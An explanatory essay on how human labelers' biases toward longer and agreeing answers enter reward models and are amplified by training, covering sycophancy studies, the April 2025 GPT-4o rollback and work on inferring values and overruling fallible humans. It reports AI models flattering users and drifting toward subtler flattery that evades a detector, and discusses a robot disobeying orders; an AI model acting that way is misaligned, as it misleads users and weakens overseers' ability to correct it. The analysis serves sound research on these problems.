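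Suppose a developer has trusted labels for 200 pairs, and the better answer is the longer one in 100 of them and the shorter one in the other 100. If ordinary labelers are wrong on 20% of each group, length has no visible effect on their errors. If they are wrong on 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, the overall error rate is still 20%, but the labelers favor longer answers. A difference this large would show up clearly in 200 pairs. Detecting a five-point difference with 80% probability would take about 1,000 pairs in each group, which gets expensive when a doctor or lawyer has to provide every trusted label.

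Elhassan and colleagues could compare their clinicians' choices with the same clinicians' scores. The preferred answers tended to score worse for harmlessness and accuracy. This mismatch appeared with long case descriptions and also with short ones, where failures of accuracy and harmlessness were much less common.

This test can't find a bias that the trusted judges share. It also works only if the trusted judges and the ordinary labelers answer the same question. A pharmacist's judgment about which answer gives the right dose doesn't show that labelers were wrong about which answer was easier to read.

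### Look for features that predict the choice

A developer without many trusted labels can still check which features of an answer predict that labelers will choose it. The usual method, logistic regression, has the same form as the reward model's formula, but with a short list of named features:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_1 \cdot \text{length} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{agreement} + \beta_3 \cdot \text{quality})$$

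Each feature is a difference between A and B. Length, for example, could be 1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. Fitting the formula to the labels gives the weights. If the weight on length, $\beta_1$, is 0.4 and two answers are otherwise alike, labelers choose the longer one about 60% of the time, since $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.6$.

The method can test many suspicions using labels the developer already has, but a weight on length doesn't prove bias. Longer answers often contain more, and if the regression has a poor measure of quality, the weight on length will partly reflect that better content. Suspect features also occur together. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study how length and flattery are linked in AI answers in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A regression that includes only one of these features may attribute the other's effect to it. The regression also won't reveal the effect of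 a feature that nobody thought to include.

### How strongly do labelers favor length?

Estimates of how often people prefer longer answers vary widely. Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that chosen answers in Anthropic's public dataset average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of less than 2%. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, includes human comparisons of relevance in Hindi, in which people favored the longer answer 85.6% of the time. Neither figure isolates a bias, because a small gap in averages can hide strong preferences that point in opposite directions on different prompts, and a longer answer may really be more relevant.

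An experiment can do better by changing the length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked 51 lawyers to compare them. The lawyers chose the document with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. But that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so always choosing the longer document would have picked it far more often than the lawyers did.

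The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker documents so that they were longer than the stronger ones. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs, all of which they had seen in the original form. They had chosen the stronger document 70.3% of the time before the change, and chose it only 43.7% of the time afterward. To estimate the role of length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

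$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is the part of the lawyers' preference that goes with length, and $Q$ is the rest. $L$ is half the difference between the two results, or about 13 percentage points, which leaves 7 points for $Q$. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over chance, but $L$ could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 21 points.

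This is the best evidence here that length itself sways experts, but it isn't conclusive. The rewritten documents may have contained more useful analysis, which would have given the lawyers a reason to switch. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the stronger document 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. They may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was, and a regression on word counts could miss that.

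### How strongly do labelers favor agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provided early evidence. It described answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features and fitted a regression to the human labels. Other things equal, labelers somewhat favored answers that matched the user's beliefs, and they also favored truthful answers. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model, so a short list of features captured much of what that model had learned.

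Newer work finds a weaker and less consistent effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers three datasets, including Anthropic's, and accounts for whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. In those cases, preferring the answer that agrees with the user is not a mistake. The paper also cites earlier work that found slightly more flattery in preferred answers across four datasets.

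*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that people in controlled comparisons chose the more sycophantic answer only about 50% of the time, compared with 75–85% for AI judges. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people chat with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their preference may have been stronger than that of labelers judging someone else's conversation because they were choosing a companion for their own.

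A preference for a receptive tone can also look like a preference for agreement. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote comments giving moral advice to sound more receptive while keeping the same judgment. Readers' ratings of the rewrites of human-written comments averaged about 1 on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 is a definite preference for the rewrite. In a regression that doesn't measure tone, this preference could look like a liking for flattery. The most useful test would therefore use prompts where the user is wrong and compare a polite answer that agrees with an equally polite one that corrects the error.

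### Do tired labelers make different errors?

A tired labeler might click carelessly, which adds random error, or use a shortcut such as choosing the longer answer, which adds bias. Much of the writing on these effects is conjecture. In *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), researchers who wanted to account for fatigue when assigning work found no published values for its effect on specific tasks. They assumed fatigue might set in after 50 labels and illustrated their method with a 2% drop in performance at each threshold.

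Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that labelers under sustained strain may come to prefer different answers, and that people working in the same conditions may shift together. They have not yet tested this, but they make five testable predictions and plan to audit public AI models for signs such as how quickly and strongly an answer validates the user's feelings before giving advice. A chatbot could be effusive for many reasons, however, and the researchers do not claim to infer how any particular model was trained. Testing the labelers directly would require records of their hours, breaks and previous tasks, which are usually unavailable. Most public evidence on strain is about people who moderate harmful content, and little is about people who compare chatbot answers.

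Measurements do exist for other kinds of labeling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over about ten weeks. Their agreement beyond chance fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. As the work went on, two of the students also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which suggests they were labeling without much thought.

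The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. But these gaps were much longer in later batches, some of which coincided with tests and deadlines at the university, so it is hard to separate fatigue from distraction or a gradual drift in standards. Speed did not explain the decline, since the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement stayed high, and worked at about the same pace whether or not they agreed about a tweet. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, and it can't show whether tired people favor long or flattering answers.

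*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that labelers speed up over roughly their first 25 tweets. A regression that fits a single line to a whole session would mix this practice effect with any later fatigue.

In a regression on pairwise labels, the developer should also include a term that multiplies length by position in the session, to show whether labelers rely more on length as they go. Position alone can't favor either answer, because both appear at the same moment. Placing pairs with trusted labels at random points in each session would make the result more reliable, because the late pairs would be no harder on average than the early ones. If tired labelers do rely more on length, shorter sessions might help even though extra labels would not.

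## How training enlarges a bias that labelers share

Training can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong one in the answers, because it keeps pushing toward whatever scores highest even after the policy matches the labelers' percentages. This matters because many of the biases that researchers find in labels look small enough to ignore. If 53% of labelers pick the flattering answer where an unbiased group would split evenly, the trained chatbot may flatter far more than 53% of the time. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training amplifies sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing with a user's false belief.

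### Training multiplies the odds

Before training against the reward model, the policy gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ some probability, $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$. Training then maximizes the average score, minus a penalty for drifting from that starting point. The policy that does this best has an exact formula:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

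Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The strength of optimization is $\beta$, which rises as the developer relaxes the penalty for drifting. If one answer scores one point higher than another, training multiplies its relative probability by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by 55 when $\beta$ is 4.

Now take any trait that an answer either has or lacks, and let $g$ be 1 if it has the trait and 0 if not. The share of answers with the trait changes by

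$$\text{new share} - \text{old share} = \frac{\text{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance over the starting policy's answers is positive when answers with the trait tend to have larger weights $e^{\beta r}$ than answers without it. Training makes the trait more common exactly when this covariance is positive, whether or not anyone wanted the trait.

For sycophancy, the odds are easier to follow. Let $m_1$ be the average weight of the answers that agree with the user's false belief, and $m_0$ the average weight of those that correct it. Then

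$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

When optimization is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the comparison of weights becomes a comparison of average scores. Agreement grows if the mean gap is positive:

$$\Delta = \text{mean score of agreeing answers} - \text{mean score of correcting answers} > 0$$

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing $N$ answers from the policy and keeping the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for this method. A larger $N$ favors traits overrepresented among the top-ranked answers.

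### A small lean becomes a large one

Suppose a user thinks that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. Half of the starting policy's answers agree, and agreeing adds 0.5 to an answer's score. If the two groups of answers are otherwise alike, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.5\beta}$. The first column of results below follows from that ratio, and the other columns show the results when fewer answers agree at the start.

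| Optimization strength $\beta$ | Agreeing answers, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 82% | 33% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |

A reward model learns a gap of 0.5 when about 62% of labelers choose the agreeing answer. At a strength of 1, a policy that started from an even split also agrees about 62% of the time. At a strength of 4, it agrees 88% of the time, even though the labels are the same. The 53% lean, which corresponds to a gap of 0.12, becomes 62% at a strength of 4 and 77% at a strength of 10. A policy that almost never agreed with the false belief at the start is much safer, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

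The same arithmetic applies when labelers disagree and nobody is wrong, so training can hide a disagreement as well as enlarge an error. If labelers split 60–40 over which of two answers they like, and the policy starts out giving each equally often, a strength of 4 makes it give the majority's choice 84% of the time.

Under strong optimization, a few extreme scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every correcting answer scores 0, except for one excellent correction in a hundred that scores 3. Agreeing answers still score higher on average, and at an optimization strength of 1 their share rises from 50% to 58%. But at a strength of 2 it falls to 35%, and at 4 it is below 1%, because the excellent corrections become much more common. Conversely, a few very high-scoring flattering answers can make sycophancy grow even if the reward model scores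 corrections higher on average.

### Which labels create the gap?

Only pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects can reveal how labelers trade agreement against correction. For each of these mixed pairs, let $P$ be the share of labelers who would choose the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues measure labeler bias on a prompt by averaging the log-odds over the mixed pairs:

$$B = \text{average of } \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

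If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the labelers' choices exactly, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ is the difference between the two answers' scores. The average of these differences is the mean gap, so $B = \Delta$. With enough labels and a flexible enough reward model, weak optimization will therefore increase sycophancy on that prompt if $B$ is positive.

The sign of $B$ depends on the margins by which agreement wins or loses, as well as on how often it wins. Suppose labelers choose the agreeing answer 60–40 on nine mixed pairs, but only 2% choose it on a tenth, where it endorses something dangerous. Agreement wins nine of the ten pairs and 54% of all the votes, yet $B$ is about −0.02 because the one large loss slightly outweighs the nine narrow wins.

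Labelers' actual choices may not fit the formula, because labelers can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.316 but the fitted gap is −0.066. They also prove that a large enough $B$ rules this out. For example, if the reward model's predicted shares are off by 2 percentage points on average, and all the actual and predicted shares lie between 10% and 90%, a $B$ above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. That threshold corresponds to about 56% of labelers choosing agreement on every mixed pair, so the guarantee doesn't cover smaller biases.

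Balancing the topics in a dataset doesn't remove labelers' bias toward answers that agree with the user. Labelers might prefer an answer that agrees with a conservative user on one prompt and one that agrees with a progressive user on the next. The political opinions would cancel out, but the reward model would still learn to score agreement highly.

Labelers who share a user's misconception will tend to choose the answer that repeats it, and someone judging answers to their own question always shares the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that labels from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic models than labels from other people. They haven't tested this, but a developer could easily check it before deciding to overrule its labelers.

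### How common are these gaps?

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions, mostly from the public benchmarks TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the chatbot's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

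On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, the correcting answers scored higher, so optimization should make the policy less sycophantic there. The argument for intervening concerns the large minority of prompts where the agreeing answers scored higher.

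The 30–40% may include effects other than sycophancy. The instructions could have changed the answers' tone or length as well as their verdict, and the researchers didn't control for either. They show three randomly chosen prompts, one of which asks for the chatbot's favorite color and suggests blue, so it contains no false belief to correct. Companies also often use larger reward models than the ones in this study.

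The researchers next applied best-of-N to a different policy. Picking from more answers made the chosen answer agree more often on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less often where it favored correction. This is partly expected, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to pick the answers. But it shows that a gap measured on one model's answers can predict how best-of-N will change another's.

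A version of that policy trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its starting point. Counting prompts can't predict that change, because a few large gaps can outweigh many small ones. None of these experiments measured labelers, so only the mathematics supports the link from labels to scores.

### Length grows too

Researchers have traced length further, measuring it in the labels, the scores and the trained policy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of preference data and measured length in tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared answers of similar length before and after training to see how much of the gain in reward came from length.

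| Source of the preferences | Pairs where the longer answer won | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain unrelated to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labelers, general questions | 55.7% | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Upvotes, technical questions | 59.6% | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| AI-generated pairs, dialogue | 63.1% | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

The human labels had the weakest skew toward length, yet training on them lengthened answers the most. The size of the skew in the labels is therefore a poor guide to how much longer answers will become. This may be partly because the technical answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

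Some of the growth happens in the reward model, before the policy trains on it. With the human labels, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt, far stronger than a 55.7% skew might suggest. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs. The models were confident mainly on pairs where the longer answer had won, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually favored the longer answer. Shapira's idealized theory leaves out this source of amplification, because in it the reward model matches the labels exactly.

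Singhal and colleagues also tripled the penalty for drifting, which lowers $\beta$ in the formula above from 25 to about 8. Average answer length after training on the human labels fell from 230 tokens to 120, as the theory implies, but it hardly changed on the other two datasets. Weaker optimization also holds back the traits that the developer wants, and AI judges preferred the resulting answers less often on all three datasets.

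The extra length seems to have improved the answers little. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, the policy's answers to the general questions averaged 118 tokens. AI judges preferred these answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the reward model, whose answers averaged 230 tokens. The judges may themselves have favored longer answers, so even these modest gains are uncertain.

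Using several reward models does not solve the problem if they share the error. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) averaged the scores of five reward models, each built from a separately pretrained base model. The summaries that labelers preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, but training a policy to maximize the average score doubled the length of its summaries. Copying from the source text also doubled, although labelers had only a slight preference for it. Averaging did improve quality on other measures, much as extra labelers reduce random error.

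In Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness data, about 8% of the answers labelers preferred used a list format, and so did about 8% of the answers they rejected. After training, about half of the policy's answers used one, which a visible bias in the labels can't explain. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can push a policy toward kinds of answers that are rare in the labeled data, where all the reward models make the same error. A developer who corrected every biased label could still get this result.

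Newer models show the same growth in length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard reinforcement learning method lengthened the average answer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 on a chat benchmark. A modified method kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the model didn't need to double the length of its answers to improve.

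### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28, after users complained that it flattered them absurdly. OpenAI also found that it validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

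OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

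The formula shows how a new signal could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing with the user 0.4 lower than correcting them, and user feedback scores it 0.6 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the combined gap is −0.2. Changing only the weights, to 50% each, makes the gap +0.1. At a strength of 4, a policy that began by agreeing half the time would agree 31% of the time with the first weights and 60% with the second.

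Tests with users didn't expose the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that people in a trial preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose the version users preferred. Like the thumbs ratings, the trial largely measured whether people liked the answers, so it was a poor check on a bias in what people like. ChatGPT users also judge answers to their own prompts, which Shapira's conjecture predicts will be the worst arrangement.

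This episode supports part of the mechanism, since it is plausibly a case of a reward that favored agreement producing a more agreeable policy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users liked. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it changed several things at once without publishing a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The version it restored was also sycophantic, which suggests that the new signal was not the only cause. The episode also doesn't show how paid labelers choose between pairs of answers, because the thumbs data came from users.

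Users' reaction suggests that people don't simply want flattery. Some liked individual answers in the trial, but others hated the overall behavior once it reached everyone. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which still relies on users' judgment, but on a different question from whether they liked the last answer.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the labels as they are and adjusts the score during training. It subtracts an amount $\lambda$ from any answer that agrees with a false belief:

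$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A$$

$A$ is 1 if the user has a false belief and the answer agrees with it, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting policy's level. Subtracting $\lambda$ multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so the odds of agreeing after training become

$$\text{odds before} \times e^{-\beta\lambda} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

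These equal the original odds when $e^{\beta\lambda} = m_1/m_0$. If $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$, training wouldn't increase agreement anyway, and the penalty should be zero. Hence

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the muscle example, $\lambda$ is 0.5 at every strength, which exactly cancels the bonus. Half the answers still agree with the false belief after training, because the penalty only prevents that share from growing. Reducing sycophancy below the starting policy's level requires a larger penalty.

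This is the smallest correction in the sense that no other policy meeting the condition is closer to the one ordinary training would produce. The researchers measure the distance between policies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Part of that distance comes from the total share of agreeing answers, and the rest comes from the relative probabilities within the agreeing and correcting groups. Because every agreeing answer loses the same amount, the relative probabilities within each group stay as ordinary training would have set them. Only the total share changes, and only as much as the condition requires.

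In practice a developer would have to use one penalty for many prompts, since calculating a separate one for each would take too much computation. A single penalty holds sycophancy steady only on average. Suppose two prompts have gaps of 0.2 and 0.8, the strength is 4, and the policy initially agrees 50% of the time on each. A penalty of 0.5 keeps the average at 50%, but after training the policy agrees 23% of the time on the first prompt and 77% on the second.

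The method depends above all on detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief through selective framing. Suppose the detector in the muscle example misses one agreeing answer in five. At a strength of 4, the share of agreeing answers rises to 69%, compared with 88% without a penalty. The missed answers grow from 10% of all answers to 45%, because they keep their bonus while the others lose it. Training would shift the policy toward subtler flattery, and a developer who used the same detector to measure success would record a drop in sycophancy even though it had risen. Penalties can also make other traits worse, as Lamparth and colleagues found when they penalized length.

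Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a signal of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a later, related approach, in which the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI gave no results for the same model without that signal, so we can't say how much of the drop came from it. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that it wasn't connecting with users.

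The penalty also requires the developer to know when the user is wrong. If it applied to every prompt, it would punish the policy for agreeing with users who are right. The experiments used an answer key to check the user's belief, but most real prompts don't have one. Someone or something else has to judge the belief, and the labelers' preference for agreement doesn't show whether the user is right.

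## What labels alone cannot reveal

Penalizing length raises a similar difficulty, because the developer has to know how much of the labelers' preference for long answers is a mistake. The developer can't learn this from the labels, however many it collects.

### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose a labeler's choice between answers A and B depends on their quality and their length. Write $q$ for an answer's quality leaving length aside, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Then

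$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((q_A - q_B) + b(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

With enough labels, the developer can estimate $b$. When both answers are long or both are short, the length term drops out, so these pairs show how labelers judge quality. Pairs that differ in length then show how much length adds. Suppose $b$ is 0.5, so labelers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 62% of the time.

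Perhaps people value length, a long answer really is worth $q + 0.5$, and the labelers judged correctly. Or perhaps people value only $q$, and a bias makes every long answer look 0.5 better than it is. Both explanations put the same numbers into the formula, so they predict the same labels on every pair. So does any mixture of the two. If length is worth $c$ and the bias is $b - c$, then $c$ cancels:

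$$c(\ell_A - \ell_B) + (b - c)(\ell_A - \ell_B) = b(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

A million more labels would make the estimate of $b$ more precise and leave $c$ as uncertain as before.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a version of this for labelers who differ in how strongly they favor a feature. If enough labelers have judged the same pairs, their labels reveal how biased each one is relative to the others, but not how biased they are on average. Suppose Ana and Ben compare long and short answers with the same content. Ana chooses the long one 62% of the time and Ben 73%. All three rows of this table fit their labels exactly.

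| Assumption | What length is worth | Ana's bias | Ben's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length is worth nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ana is unbiased | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben is unbiased | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Ben favors length by 0.5 more than Ana in every row, but the rows lead to very different policies. If half of the starting policy's answers are long, training at a strength of 4 leaves that share at 50% with the first row's scores, but raises it to 88% with the second row's and 98% with the third's.

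Asking a different kind of question can sometimes remove this kind of ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) concerns reward models that predict both an average score for each answer and how widely opinions of it vary. Doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so pairwise labels can't determine the scale. The paper proposes asking whether a single answer's quality exceeds a low bar and whether it exceeds a high one. These questions would not determine how much length adds to an answer's quality, though, because a labeler who overrates long answers in a comparison can also overrate them one at a time.

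### Any behavior fits any values

The problem goes well beyond length. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person as a set of goals $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns goals into behavior and contains all of the person's errors and biases. The observer sees the behavior $\pi$ and looks for a pair that explains it:

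$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behavior and any goals, some planner would produce that behavior from those goals. One such planner produces the behavior whatever the goals are. So even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't rule out any goals from that knowledge alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd explanations that fit any behavior. A labeler who keeps choosing flattering answers might want nothing and click on flattery by reflex. They might want exactly what they choose, and so never make a mistake. Or they might hate every answer they choose and be so bad at pursuing their goals that they pick the worst option each time.

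Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation favors the absurd ones, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behavior itself. An absurd explanation adds only a line or two to that program. A realistic one has to add much more, such as the size of each bias and when it applies. They mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to include both the effect and how it differs between goods.

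Armstrong and Mindermann can only conjecture that realistic explanations of a person's behavior are always more complex than the simplest unrealistic ones, and one of their arguments is that nobody has found a simple realistic one. Another of their results doesn't depend on this conjecture. If you reverse all the goals in a realistic explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever goals it has, the behavior is the same and the program describing it is barely longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites, even if you count the program's running time as well as its length.

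No developer will conclude that labelers hate what they choose. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions. Their result means that a developer can't rely on an algorithm to discover labelers' biases from labels alone, however clever the algorithm or numerous the labels. A standard reward model also makes a normative assumption, that labelers want what they choose, apart from random slips.

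### Better prediction doesn't solve it

Paul Christiano argues in the 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that even with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, we still wouldn't know how to extract what the person wants. A system that predicts people perfectly can imitate them, mistakes included. To do better than they do, it needs a model of which parts of their behavior are mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that doesn't show which of the predicted choices were good.

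Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. They are less plausible for designing a city, where it is unclear what a person who made no mistakes would do.

The argument applies to how developers test reward models, since they usually use labels held back from training. On pairs where 62% of labelers choose the longer of two equally good answers, a reward model that favors length predicts 62% of the labels, while one that ignores length can do no better than 50%. If the preference for length is a bias, the better reward model scores lower. A developer who overrules its labelers on these pairs therefore can't use agreement with them to judge whether the correction worked.

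*Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily do worse.

They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. After six days, a model that allowed only for random errors assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the task. A model that also allowed for procrastination, caused by giving too much weight to the present, never assigned this a high probability.

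An algorithm can infer biases if somebody lists the possible ones in advance. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a model that allowed for false beliefs and temptation. When a simulated person went to a donut shop on two trips and a vegetarian café on one, the model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. The model could separate temptation from preference in this case because temptation depended on how close the route went to the donuts. In the formula above, the bias toward length adds the same amount to every long answer, so the labels would look the same if the labelers actually valued length.

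### An attempt to learn the biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn biases without specifying them in advance. They simulated agents moving around small grids with some squares worth visiting and others worth avoiding. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted. Half of the agents also made random errors. A neural network had to learn how each agent planned and which squares it valued.

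Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed an agent plans the same way on every grid. In one version, they also revealed the true values on 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, so the network could learn the agent's biases there and apply them to the rest. In another, they revealed no values but assumed the agent was close to rational, and first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner. They then measured how much of the available reward someone would collect by acting on the inferred values.

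| Method | Share of available reward, average over all agents | Moves predicted correctly, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% | 61% |
| Assume random errors only | 80% | 60% |
| Learn biases, with values known on most grids | 90% | 62% |
| Learn biases, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learn biases, with neither aid | 3% | 72% |

The last row illustrates Christiano's argument. Without an assumption connecting behavior to values, the network predicted the agent's moves best but recovered almost nothing of what the agent wanted.

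The successful versions were less precise than exact calculation. For a perfect planner, exact calculation recovered 98% of the available reward, compared with 87% for the network that was given most of the values. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Better networks could reduce this imprecision, but the assumptions would still be necessary. The assumption that people plan in the same way everywhere is also a strong one for labelers, who may favor length in essays but not in recipes.

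### When overruling a fallible human pays

Suppose the developer did have a correct model of how its labelers err. Milli and colleagues worked out what it would gain by using the model to overrule them. Their robot takes orders from a fallible human and has to learn from those orders what the human wants. The human is more likely to order better actions:

$$P(\text{order } a) \propto e^{\text{value}(a)/\text{noise}}$$

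With only two actions to choose from, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot has to infer the weights. Milli and colleagues define the robot's "autonomy advantage" as

$$\Delta = \text{average value of the robot's action} - \text{average value of the ordered action}$$

They prove that $\Delta$ is never negative for a robot that has the correct model and makes the best use of the orders so far. This holds because the robot can always choose to obey, and it disobeys only when all the evidence, including the latest order, favors another action. It will sometimes overrule a good order, but on average it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys. Such a robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes.

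In the simulations, the human chose among ten actions with ten features each. The researchers drew the features and the human's weights at random and set the noise to 2. The robot used the weights that made the human's past orders most probable. As it learned, it disobeyed more often and gained more, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was best. With a more error-prone human, the robot took longer to learn when to disobey but eventually gained more from it.

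Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features. With irrelevant features added, it was more obedient than with the correct list and still did better than blind obedience. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and $\Delta$ could fall below zero. If the human cares about something the robot can't represent, a sensible order can look like a mistake.

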